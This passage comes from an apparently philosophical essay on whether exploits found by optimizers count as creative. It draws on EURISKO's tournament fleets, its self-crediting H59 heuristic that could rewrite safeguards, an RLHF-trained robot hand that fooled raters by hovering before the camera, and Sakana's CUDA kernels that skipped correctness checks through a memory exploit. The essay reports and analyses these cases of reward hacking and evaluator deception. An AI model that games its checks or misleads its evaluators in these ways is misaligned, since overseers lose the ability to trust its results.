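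Langkau also holds that computer programs cannot engage in creative processes, although their products can be new, surprising and valuable. On this view, Move 37 can be a creative product even though no creative process produced it, and flipping the Lego block is original nonsense unless it is valuable to someone. Silver argues instead that learning by self-play is itself creative, because the program keeps trying new strategies, adopts those that work and makes millions of "micro discoveries". Langkau's post gives no argument for its view, and Silver's argument may show only that self-play is productive.

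Comparing the two cases doesn't require choosing between Silver's view and Langkau's. Silver's description also fits the arm, which tried movements and kept those that earned a reward, though on a much smaller scale. Both systems therefore used a creative process on Silver's view, and neither did on Langkau's. The cases do differ as products, but Langkau makes a product's value depend on needs and interests without specifying whose.

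### Wiggins's rules for creative systems

A formal framework might be expected to remove that gap. Boden describes creative thinking as the exploration, and sometimes the transformation, of a space of possible ideas. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, makes this more exact. He starts with a universe of all possible concepts and adds three sets of rules:

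- R determines which concepts belong to the space, such as harmonizations of a hymn tune in the style of Bach. Wiggins supposes that the people working in an area largely agree on R.
- T is the technique by which a particular creator searches. An expert organist and a beginning student of harmony may share R but differ greatly in T.
- E determines which results are valuable.

Rules can give a concept any number from 0 to 1, and Wiggins counts 0.5 or more as a yes.

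Nothing guarantees that a search will stay inside the space. Let C be the set of concepts that R accepts and S the set that the creator reaches by using T. In simplified notation, the concepts that fall outside the space, and the valuable ones among them, are

$$B = S \setminus C, \qquad V = \{\,b \in B : E(b) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

Wiggins uses the term "aberration" for cases where B isn't empty. The word is deliberately negative, to reflect the hostility new styles often meet in the arts. Aberration is perfect if everything in B is valuable, productive if only some of it is, and pointless if none of it is. He suggests revising R to admit the new concepts if the aberration is perfect, changing T so that the creator stops producing them if it is pointless, and doing both if it is productive.

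Move 37 fits this scheme well. If R contains the conventions of good play, including the one about the third and fourth lines, and winning is the criterion in E, then the move, considered by itself, is a perfect aberration. Go players responded as Wiggins recommends, by revising their conventions. If R contains only the rules of the game, the move was already inside the space and wasn't an aberration. It would be no less impressive, because Wiggins thinks that finding a very hard-to-reach point in an existing space can be more significant than changing the space.

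Suppose that R covers ways of stacking one brick on another, so that the flip falls outside it. How we classify the flip then depends on E. If E is the stated objective, the classification differs depending on whether we use only the faulty grasping test or the whole published reward, in which a grasp is worth 0.25.

| What E measures | Result for the flip | Type of aberration | Wiggins's remedy |
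|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty grasping test | Passes | Perfect | Revise R |
| The whole reward, with a stack worth 1 | 0.25, below the threshold | Pointless | Change T |
| The designers' intent, a stacked brick | Fails | Pointless | Change T |

In the first row, the remedy is to count flipping a brick as a way of stacking it, which nobody who builds robot hands would accept. The remedy in the other two rows is more sensible, but it doesn't correct the mistake, which was in the reward. The arm's technique came from that reward, so the natural repair is to correct it and retrain the arm. In Wiggins's terms, this means changing E as the researchers wrote it, but his remedies for aberration change only R and T. He mentions modifying E for a different failure, in which the space contains nothing of value, but leaves open how to do it.

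In Wiggins's framework, E evaluates concepts by "whatever criteria we may consider appropriate", and he explicitly leaves the question of value for another time. Discussing aberration, he says that acceptability depends on the audience the creator is playing to. The arm's audience could be the reward function, Popov's team or roboticists in general. We can use the framework to work out what follows from each choice, but it gives no basis for choosing among them.

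Its one restriction on E is that E must be independent of R. If only things that already fit the accepted rules could be valuable, no aberration could succeed, and Wiggins expects that creative work would eventually stagnate unless the space were infinite. This excludes a crude version of the intent standard, on which a solution is valuable only if it is the kind the designer had in mind. Anyone applying that version would have rejected Move 37 before seeing how the game went. A standard that requires only that the red brick end up on top of the blue one is independent of R, since an arm that tossed the brick into place would meet it. But the reward that the flip collected is also independent of R, because it did not depend on how bricks are normally stacked.

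## EURISKO's fleets and the tournament that changed its rules

In the cases so far, the team that first judged a solution had also written the objective, so it is hard to separate their judgment of the solution from their disappointment as designers. A tournament separates these roles, because the organizers write the rules and the entrants have their own aims. In 1981 and 1982, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won two war-game tournaments with fleets that his program EURISKO had helped design. The fleets served Lenat's intent, which was to win, and were exploits only in relation to what the game's designers had in mind.

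### How the program designed a fleet

In the game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the game suited his program because the fleets' designs decided most battles and tactics hardly mattered. There were also far too many designs to try them all. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly 10 options each, which makes about 10<sup>50</sup> possible ships, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

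EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, including one for its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas, were records of the same kind, so the program could modify them too. Lenat added 146 Traveller concepts by hand. His record for the energy gun bears the date 4 June 1981, only a month before the first tournament. The program then worked in a cycle:

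- It altered earlier fleets, threw out the illegal ones and simulated battles between the rest, each of which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
- It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and framed several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winning design.
- It checked these rules against the records of past battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others.
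- If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved at a lower worth and tried a very different fleet next.

Lenat started EURISKO with about 20 large, fairly fast ships, each carrying one huge gun. The game's designers had run a computer analysis that convinced them such a fleet was the best possible. EURISKO moved steadily away from it, towards more and smaller ships with heavier armour. It lowered the energy gun's worth from 500 to 100 after finding that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it. It also formed a general rule that the right choice was nearly always close to an extreme but not quite at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. According to the fleet list in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), 75 of them were slow missile ships of a single class, which were cheap because their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids.

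Other features depended on quirks in the rules. Most of the ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed hits that would otherwise have damaged something important. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The published list gives the main ships a crew of 131, but the trick would also work for them if 100 people could run one.

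EURISKO found its strangest ship by accident. In one simulated battle, a poor fleet survived because it included a tiny, very agile "lifeboat" that none of the enemy's weapons could hit. EURISKO adopted the lifeboat and then looked for a ship that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with an enormous weapon that was easy to aim but harmless to well-armoured ships. Lenat describes one lifeboat, but the published list has seven ships of the class that players identify as the lifeboat.

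### The first win, and who deserved the credit

The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981, with six knockout rounds. Most entrants brought about 20 big ships. In Lenat's typical battle, the opponent sank 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own. After the second exchange, EURISKO had 70 ships left and the opponent had 11. After two more, EURISKO had 46 and the opponent had 1.

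Pete, a Traveller player, in the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, attributes this to Lanchester's law, a rule from military theory. It measures a side's strength by the killing power of one unit times the square of the number of units. In the first exchange each of EURISKO's ships sank 5/96 of a ship on average, and each enemy ship sank 15/20, so the strengths were

$$\tfrac{5}{96}\times 96^2 = 480 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{15}{20}\times 20^2 = 300.$$

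One enemy ship was about 14 times as deadly as one of EURISKO's, but EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships. If a fleet's strength grows with the square of its size, EURISKO's numbers gave it an advantage of about 23 to 1, which more than offset the enemy's advantage per ship.

The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later ones gave up in the first or second exchange. The last opponent had a similar, heavily armoured fleet but no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw and repair everything else, and start the battle again, as often as he liked. The opponent surrendered, so the most blatant loophole decided the final without being used. Only the first battle seems to have run its full course.

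Lenat says the win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States, but Hobby Pages reports that there were three national competitions in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off between them. The runner-up's fleet shows that a person could come up with the basic idea of many small, armoured ships without EURISKO, though apparently not the specialist ships.

Lenat split the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. The program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through its results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40% is too generous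 to the program, since Lenat was trying to promote it. The opening post suggests that the game may simply have been vulnerable to anyone who could simulate a lot of battles. That suggestion is reasonable, but it is harder to test because Lenat never released the source code.

### New rules and a second win

Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, drafted changes to the rules after the first season. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) observes that the winners had been "the 'Rocks'", not the shiny wedge-shaped ships many people expected. He thought the tournament worked but needed better balance. Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, and some games had gone past 400 turns without a result. His draft would have limited missiles, given every ship some chance of being hit, stopped players from fitting single weapons just to absorb damage,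 and abolished repairs during a tournament. He doesn't mention Lenat or EURISKO, and he describes the single-weapon trick as something designers in general were doing.

Lenat confirms that the organizers made big guns much cheaper and banned repairs, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes him as saying they announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 contest. But a copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, survives in a computer directory labelled with Lenat's initials and the name of his earlier program, AM, so he probably knew months ahead what sort of changes to expect.

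Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still applied. The 1982 fleet was nearly the reverse of the first, with most of its ships very fast and unarmoured. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first, but it won at the University of Maryland. In the final, the opponent again resigned without firing because the fleet included a ship with strong offence and practically no defence. Neither Hobby Pages nor Pete could find a list of this fleet, so Lenat's brief description is most of what we know about it.

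Lenat told Johnson that the organizers were very unhappy about the second win and "basically asked us not to compete again", saying they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He stayed away. This account rests on his word alone. In his paper, which he revised in October 1982, he still looks forward to the 1983 contest and its new rules, so either the request came some time after the win or he did not take it as final at first.

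### H59, a heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

EURISKO also produced an exploit that worked against Lenat. H59 was one of the first heuristics the program created for itself, and its worth soon reached 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he couldn't see what made it so good. He eventually found that whenever the program made a new high-worth conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

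This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat wrote. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

H59 was nearly perfect by the program's own measure of worth, but it contributed nothing Lenat wanted. We can't get a separate verdict from the field, because Lenat, who had designed the measure, was the only person in a position to accept or reject H59. The fleets, however, had to get past organizers and opponents who had no stake in the program's success.

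### Person, domain and field

Csikszentmihalyi's systems account is the best-known attempt to make such people part of the definition of creativity. In his 1988 essay *Society, Culture, and Person*, he argues that we should ask where creativity is before we ask what it is, and he places it in the interaction between a person, a domain and a field. A domain is a set of symbolic rules and procedures, such as algebra. The person learns the domain and introduces a variation. The field consists of the gatekeepers who decide whether to add the variation to the domain, where later people will learn it. In the visual arts, these include teachers, critics, collectors and museum curators. He compares this to evolution, in which the person produces variation, the field selects and the domain passes on the result.

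In his 1996 book *Creativity*, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi defines creativity as an act, idea or product that changes an existing domain or turns it into a new one. He adds that a domain can't change without the explicit or implicit consent of its field. He argues that other people must be involved because a thought is new only by comparison with some existing standard, and we can't tell whether it is valuable until others have evaluated it. Without competent outsiders, he says, we can't reliably check the claims of people who merely believe they are creative.

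The second reason supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. We may need a jury to establish that someone is guilty, but the verdict doesn't make the person guilty. Csikszentmihalyi makes the stronger claim in a 1999 handbook chapter, *Implications of a Systems Perspective for the Study of Creativity*, where he argues that "creativity" has a useful meaning only if it refers to something that other people recognize and adopt. In his view, originality may be an admirable trait, but it isn't creativity without public recognition.

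For the fleets, the domain within the game could be either the written rules, which belonged to the publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, or the players' shared knowledge of how to build a good fleet under those rules. Lenat and EURISKO together produced the variation. The account has no obvious place for a program, but because it puts so little weight on the originator's mental traits, the 60/40 split is less of a problem for it than for a theory that requires an intention to create.

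The field is harder to identify, because three groups had some claim to judge the work.

The organizers accepted the fleet as legal, declared it the winner and made EURISKO an honorary admiral in the game's imaginary navy. The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine for the game, then published a full list of the ships, so other players could study and copy them. Nobody had misled the organizers about what the fleet was, whereas gatekeepers who see only a product's appearance can be misled.

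The players laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. The rules and the dice decided who won, so winning shows that the fleet met the stated objective, but not that players accepted the design. Housman provides some evidence that they did when he writes that rocks and missiles "continue to gain in advantage". Decades later, collins355 reposted the list in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* for a new generation of players, because it was part of the history of both Traveller and AI.

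AI researchers were interested in the fleets for different reasons. Lenat wanted to show that a discovery program could find something useful and new to mankind, and the fleets were among his best evidence. But his colleagues mostly argued about how such programs worked. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM, which had rediscovered parts of arithmetic, met with surprise and controversy. The AI researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was novel and interesting, but a failure of method because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain it. Lenat and Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which led them to ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program discovers. A winning fleet does little to answer that, since it could come from a good method, an easy game or a skilful user.

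### Whether a ban is a rejection

The organizers' new rules can look like a rejection. If the field decides what enters the domain, and it changed the rules to keep these designs out, then it selected against them and the fleet failed.

But Csikszentmihalyi's definition depends on whether the work changed the domain. By that test the fleet did very well, because few tournament entries cause the organizers to rewrite the rules. The ban on repairs also suggests that other players had already accepted the lifeboat as a good tactic, since organizers ban a tactic when they expect people to copy it.

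Changing the domain is too generous a test on its own, though. A burglar who finds a new way to open a safe may change how manufacturers build safes, and H59 permanently changed EURISKO because Lenat had to protect part of the code from it. If every change counts, H59 was a creative contribution to EURISKO's architecture. Requiring the field's consent is supposed to exclude such cases, since Lenat consented to the protected code but not to H59. Similarly, the organizers consented to new rules, but whether they consented to the fleet is a separate question.

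In 1981 the field seems to have accepted the fleet as a contribution under the old rules. The organizers could have disqualified it or refused to let Lenat use the repair trick, but they let the win stand. The field then decided that it preferred a game in which nobody could make that contribution again, but the new rules applied only to later contests. H59 never had a similar period of acceptance, because the only thing in its favor was a number in a slot.

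Another of EURISKO's finds shows that closing a loophole can be a way of acknowledging a discovery. The program was working on the programming language in which Lenat had written it, and tried putting a quick test for identical items before a slower, more general test for equality. To Lenat's surprise, this made the general test faster. A small bug in the language was responsible, and its maintainers fixed it at once. The fix made EURISKO's trick pointless, but it wasn't a rejection, because the maintainers were glad to learn about the bug. Housman's draft has a somewhat similar tone, since he writes about balance and unrealistic rules and doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

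The events of 1982 are less favourable. If Lenat's account is right, the organizers responded to the second win by asking the winner to leave. That would be a rejection of the competitor, but we can't infer from it what they thought of the design. They may have disliked a fleet that won through loopholes, or they may have believed that people would stop entering a contest that a computer always won. Only the first reason would be a judgment about the fleet's value.

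### Neglected work

The usual objection to the systems account is that fields overlook great work. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900, sixteen years after his death. Many musicians of the later eighteenth century considered J. S. Bach's music learned but old-fashioned, and its great public revival began only in 1829. It seems natural to say that both men were creative all along and that others were slow to notice.

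Csikszentmihalyi rejects this description. In the 1996 book he says that Mendel was not creative during his years of obscurity, because his findings weren't that important until later scientists saw what they implied for evolution. He also says that Raphael's creativity rises and falls with the taste of the age. The same reasoning applies to Bach. In the 1999 chapter he asks what, apart from unconscious conceit, justifies our belief that we understand great art so much better than van Gogh's contemporaries did. He would rather say that van Gogh's creativity came into being when enough experts felt that his paintings had something to contribute.

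Csikszentmihalyi softens this by allowing that people can be brilliant, or "personally creative", without changing any domain. Mendel could therefore have been personally creative in 1866, though not creative in the full sense. This resembles Boden's distinction between P-creativity and H-creativity, except that H-creativity requires that no one has had the idea before, while Csikszentmihalyi's full sense requires that people adopt it.

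The reply about conceit works for painting, where we have little to appeal to except taste. It is weaker for Mendel, because the biologists of 1900 had better evidence than those of 1866, and we can explain why they were right without flattering ourselves. The case of the fleets is like Mendel's. When experienced players jeered at the asteroids in 1981, they were wrong about how well the fleet would fight, and one afternoon was enough to show it. The fleet was just as effective before the first battle, even if nobody else yet had reason to think so.

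### Circularity

Another objection is that the account is circular. The field consists of the people who control entry to the domain, the domain consists of what the field has let in, and a creative product is one that gets in. A product's creativity therefore can't explain why the experts accepted it, because calling it creative means only that they accepted it.

Csikszentmihalyi answers that we have no better standard than the field's judgment. He argues that we can't tell that an object is creative just by looking at it, and that even psychologists' tests of creativity depend on raters to decide which answers are creative. His definition also gives historians something to check. They can establish from the record whether the tournament rules changed between 1981 and 1982 without first deciding whether the fleet was creative.

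This makes the account useful to an observer but not to a gatekeeper. When Housman had to decide what to do about unhittable ships, he couldn't ask what the field would accept, because he was part of the field and hadn't decided yet. He needed other reasons, and the ones he gave were that games should end, weapons should weigh something, and a variety of designs should have a chance. Some fields publish such standards in advance, while Housman had to work his out afterward. In either case the standards explain the verdict, so anyone who wants to know why a fleet is valuable will learn more from them than from the organizers' approval.

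### Rival fields

Finally, fields can disagree. Csikszentmihalyi's partial reply is that each domain has its own field and that fields vary greatly in size. He repeats the story that only four or five people at first understood Einstein's theory of relativity, yet their opinion carried enough weight to make him famous. Freud began within psychiatry, with no field of psychoanalysts to judge him, but he gathered a circle of doctors who became that field.

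On this view, a product can be creative in one domain but not in another. Lenat says that EURISKO found little that would apply to real naval design, and that most of its discoveries concerned the fine details of the game's rules. A naval architect can dismiss the fleet while a Traveller player admires it, and an AI researcher can withhold judgment until someone explains how the program found it.

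The reply doesn't work when people within a single domain disagree. In Pete's thread, players who all knew the game and had the same rules in front of them were still arguing about the 1981 fleet some 35 years later. One says it should never have qualified because it relied on disposable fuel tanks to meet the requirement for interstellar travel, which broke the principle of the contest, if not the letter. Another quotes the printed conditions to show that it complied, and says organizers who want to exclude something should write tighter rules. Pete accepts the fleet but thinks the lifeboat tactic went well beyond what was acceptable.

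The systems account gives no way to weigh these opinions. In practice the organizers prevailed, because they controlled the rules and could cancel the tournament. If their opinion therefore counts as the field's verdict, that verdict depends on who owned the game. Otherwise, we have to decide which players' judgment counts, and the three players in the thread disagree mainly about whether to judge a fleet by the rules as written or by what the organizers meant.

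## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The systems account, which makes creativity depend on a field's acceptance, is harder to defend when the judges are mistaken about what they are accepting. The players who still argue about EURISKO's fleet all know which ships were in it, but the raters in a 2017 experiment were mistaken about what they were approving, and their approval was what the optimizer was maximizing.

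### Approval as the objective

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognize but find hard to put into a formula, such as a backflip. Instead of writing a reward, they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Three processes ran at the same time:

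- The program acted in a simulated world and adjusted its behaviour to collect more predicted reward.
- The system picked pairs of clips from this behaviour, favouring pairs on which several versions of its reward predictor disagreed. A person then chose one clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell.
- The reward predictor, a neural network, adjusted its numbers to fit the choices people had made so far.

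The predictor gives every moment of a clip a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Chess ratings work on a similar principle, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, also reports that a robot meant to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Dharna and colleagues explain that this worked because the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The robot therefore didn't need the fine control that handling an object requires.

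The formula shows why the trick paid as well as a real grasp. Suppose that people prefer the hovering hand to an obvious miss nine times out of ten, and call it a tie with a real grasp. These numbers are invented, and they leave out a correction the researchers made for careless answers. The predictor then fits the choices best when

$$R_{\text{hover}} - R_{\text{miss}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{hover}} = R_{\text{grasp}}.$$

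Hovering and grasping earn the same, and hovering is presumably much easier to find by trial and error.

Christiano and colleagues describe a failure that looks similar but has a different cause. When they collected all the feedback at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of what people wanted, and new comparisons during training would have corrected it. With the hovering hand, more comparisons would only have confirmed the error, because the predictor was right about which clips people would choose.

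OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. The goal and the method of learning from people's choices stayed the same.

### What the raters approved

On the simplest gatekeeper view, a product is valuable if the people who can accept or reject it accept it. The raters had unusually complete power of this kind, since their choices were the only source of the reward. They accepted the hovering hand, so it was valuable on this view and also met the stated objective. It didn't do what the designers or the raters intended, because both wanted a grasp.

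The gatekeeper view therefore implies that hovering was valuable until the white lines appeared and then stopped being valuable. Csikszentmihalyi accepts something like this about Raphael, because tastes change. But the raters' taste didn't change, since they wanted a grasp both before and after. The lines only helped them see where the hand was.

This case is not a counterexample to Csikszentmihalyi's full account, because a few people choosing between clips are not a field, and they didn't admit anything to a domain from which others would learn it. It is still a counterexample to the simpler view that a gatekeeper's approval is enough to make something creative.

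The raters also didn't approve of the behaviour for what was new about it. They thought they saw a grasp, which would have been ordinary for a robot hand. The new part was the use of the camera angle, and they couldn't have approved of that because they hadn't noticed it. The standard definition requires originality and value in the same product, and it seems like cheating to take the originality from what the hand did and the value from what people thought it did.

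### Amabile's suitable observers

Perhaps these were just poor judges. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set conditions for who should judge creativity when she introduced the consensual assessment technique in 1982. People make something, such as a poem or a collage, and experts rate how creative it is. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, quotes the underlying definition, which is that a product is as creative as "appropriate observers independently agree" it is. Amabile's appropriate observers are people who know the product's domain. In 1996 she advised choosing judges with at least some formal training in that domain, though she allowed that some tasks need only limited expertise.

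The judges don't need explicit criteria. Jeffries explains that they may not know why a product seems creative, and that their agreement is enough. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries present relying on this agreement as a way to avoid the long dispute over definitions, since it treats judgments of creativity as subjective and doesn't prescribe a basis for them.

OpenAI doesn't say who judged the grasping clips, but the project's other tasks suggest how well its raters would meet Amabile's conditions. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents the method as a way for people with no technical experience to teach a program. In most of the robot tasks, the judges were contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm. They were given a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. Contractors who judged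 Atari games had to play the game for five minutes first.

These contractors would not meet a requirement for formal training. But training probably wouldn't have helped the grasping raters, because almost everyone already knows what picking something up looks like. A roboticist might have suspected a trick sooner but could not have confirmed it from the same flat image.

Independence is easier to satisfy, because a person can compare clips without consulting anybody. But independent judgments are informative only if the judges' mistakes are independent too. Suppose each of five judges accepts a fake grasp one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will accept the same fake with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all the mistakes come from a camera angle that the judges share, the probability is still 1 in 5, and their unanimous verdict is no more reliable than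 one person's.

Christiano and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed, but they mention inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason human feedback sometimes worked less well than simulated feedback. They also didn't ask anyone about creativity. They told the contractors to pick the clip in which better things happened, and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." If the grasping raters had similar instructions, a rater who followed them carefully would have been especially easy to fool.

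This is no objection to using the technique for poems and collages, which the judges can inspect in full. But the definition doesn't require that judges be able to see what they are judging. It also doesn't require them to give reasons, which removes a safeguard. A rater who had to justify choosing the hovering hand would have written something like "it's holding the object", and anyone with a second camera could have checked that.

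### The AI CUDA Engineer

Expert judges with full access to a product can make the same mistake. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing kernels in CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's programming platform. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Language models proposed kernels, an automatic test checked their correctness and speed, and the system used the successful ones as examples for the next round.

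Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that on 186 of 250 tasks the system's best kernel was at least as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The median speedup on those tasks was a modest 1.52 times. Their project page advertised a much larger speedup of up to 381 times for one operation. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, repeated the company's general claim that it could speed up common operations by 10 to 100 times.

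Then an outside user on Twitter tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. By 24 February Sakana had issued a statement, which Halfacree added to the top of the article. Sakana admitted that the system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by using "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", and that it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the evaluation more robust and would revise its paper and results. It added, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." The newsletter Import AI (2025) called some of the results impressive and some kernels bogus.

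Sakana's researchers met Amabile's conditions much better than the clip raters did. They knew the domain, had the code, and knew that cheating was possible. According to Halfacree, they had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. They also reported checking their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, but they still approved kernels that did not do the required computation.

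*EvoEngineer* (2025) retimed the released kernels and found that their median speedup fell from 1.13 times to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the PyTorch version. The number of tasks with a speedup fell from 63 to 22. But when the same study reran Sakana's method with the loophole closed, the median was 1.10 and 49 tasks showed a speedup. The method therefore had some real value, even though many of the kernels first used to promote it did not.

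In Sakana's revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found further loopholes in the benchmark. Their newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, which dropped to 1.49 times when they excluded the exploitable tasks. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

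The Twitter user's test counted for more than the approval of the company and everybody who had welcomed its announcement, because it showed what the kernels did. If approval had made the kernels valuable, the complaint would have been just one dissenting opinion, and nobody treated it that way.

### What informed judges would have to know

A natural repair is to say that only informed approval confers value. The clip raters didn't know where the hand was, and Sakana's readers didn't know that some kernels had skipped the check, so neither group's approval would count.

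The repair needs to specify what judges have to know. Requiring them to know everything about a product would disqualify every judge. The audience at a magic show doesn't need to know how a trick works, only that it is a trick. A more reasonable rule is that judges know enough when no further truth about the product would change their verdict.

The judges of the robot hand did not know how far its fingers were from the object. To judge a kernel, they need to know whether it computes the right answer, including on inputs outside the test, and whether the timing covers the whole calculation. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the fault to the measurement rule and recommends testing kernels on input sizes that the benchmark had held back.

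This rule makes the approval hypothetical, because judges can rarely be sure that no further fact would change their minds. Sakana's researchers presumably thought they had checked enough. The test is therefore what people would say if they knew the relevant facts, whether or not anyone ever does. By that standard, Mendel's work on peas was already valuable in 1866, provided that biologists who understood its implications would have approved of it. Csikszentmihalyi could not adopt this rule without giving up much of what he says about Mendel.

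Which facts are relevant also depends on what the judges want. A film director who needs a shot of a robot holding a ball might know exactly what the hand is doing and still prefer the apparent grasp to a real one, because it looks the same and is less likely to go wrong. OpenAI's researchers, with the same information, would reject it. More information won't settle this disagreement, so defenders of the informed-approval view also have to specify whose purposes count. If they choose the designers' purposes, their view becomes the intent standard with better-informed designers.

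A system might also change what its judges want instead of what they see. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users could know every fact about their routes and still approve only because the system had shaped their preferences. But a rule against all such influence would wrongly exclude Move 37, which changed what Go players admire. Perhaps the difference is that the players changed their minds because the move helped to win a game, and they already cared about winning.

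### Whether judges confer value or detect it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. The same question applies to the approval of informed judges. If they approve of a grasp because the hand is holding the object, then the hold seems to make the grasp valuable, and their approval is only evidence of that value. Similarly, a kernel that gives the right answer in half the time saves its users money before any judges have assessed it.

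However, judges may need to know ordinary facts about a product and still give it value by how they respond to those facts, so their need for information doesn't prove that they merely detect value. Similarly, people can't judge a joke in a language they don't understand, but the joke may be funny only because people who do understand it laugh.

One way to separate the two possibilities is to ask whether fully informed judges could all be wrong. A panel that knew a kernel produced the wrong numbers and still approved it as a way of doing the calculation would be mistaken. So would a panel that knew the hand was empty and called it a successful grasp.

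The backflip is different. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for it by hand. The robot trained on that formula did a backflip, but they thought it much less elegant than the one trained on human choices. If everyone who watched both robots agreed about which was more elegant, and the videos hid nothing, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong.

Informed approval may therefore make a product valuable when its job is to please the people who look at it. With a grasp or a kernel, people make the job important by wanting objects picked up or calculations done quickly, but their approval can't determine whether the product does that job. Anyone defending the hovering hand as valuable would have to name a job it does, as the film director could, and the raters' approval doesn't supply one.

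## The evolved oscillator that worked as a radio

Anyone who defends an exploit as valuable has to name a job it does, but it need not be the job its designer intended. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an electronic circuit that failed at its intended task and presents it as a discovery about something else.

Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it at a known rate. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted the circuit to reach a precise frequency, 25 kHz, without capacitors.

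### The experiment

Layzell built a circuit board he called the evolvable motherboard. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a 2003 article by Bird, Layzell and colleagues in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, describes it as a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that a computer could set in under a millisecond. The settings determined how ten transistors were connected. A genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution, tested settings and bred new ones mainly from those that scored best. The tests used the physical board, not a simulation, so anything in the room that affected a circuit could also affect its score.

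At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the algorithm had nothing to select. He then added a reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the resulting fitness function was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr).$$

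Here a is the average strength of the signal and f is its average frequency over 20 samples. The fraction is the lowest sampled frequency divided by the highest, so it is larger when the frequency is steadier, and the bracket is largest when f equals the target. The constant k converts frequency into voltage, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts. For example, if a signal averaged 24 kHz and varied between 23 and 25 kHz, the second term would be 3 × 0.92 × 0.96, or about 2.65 out of a possible 3.

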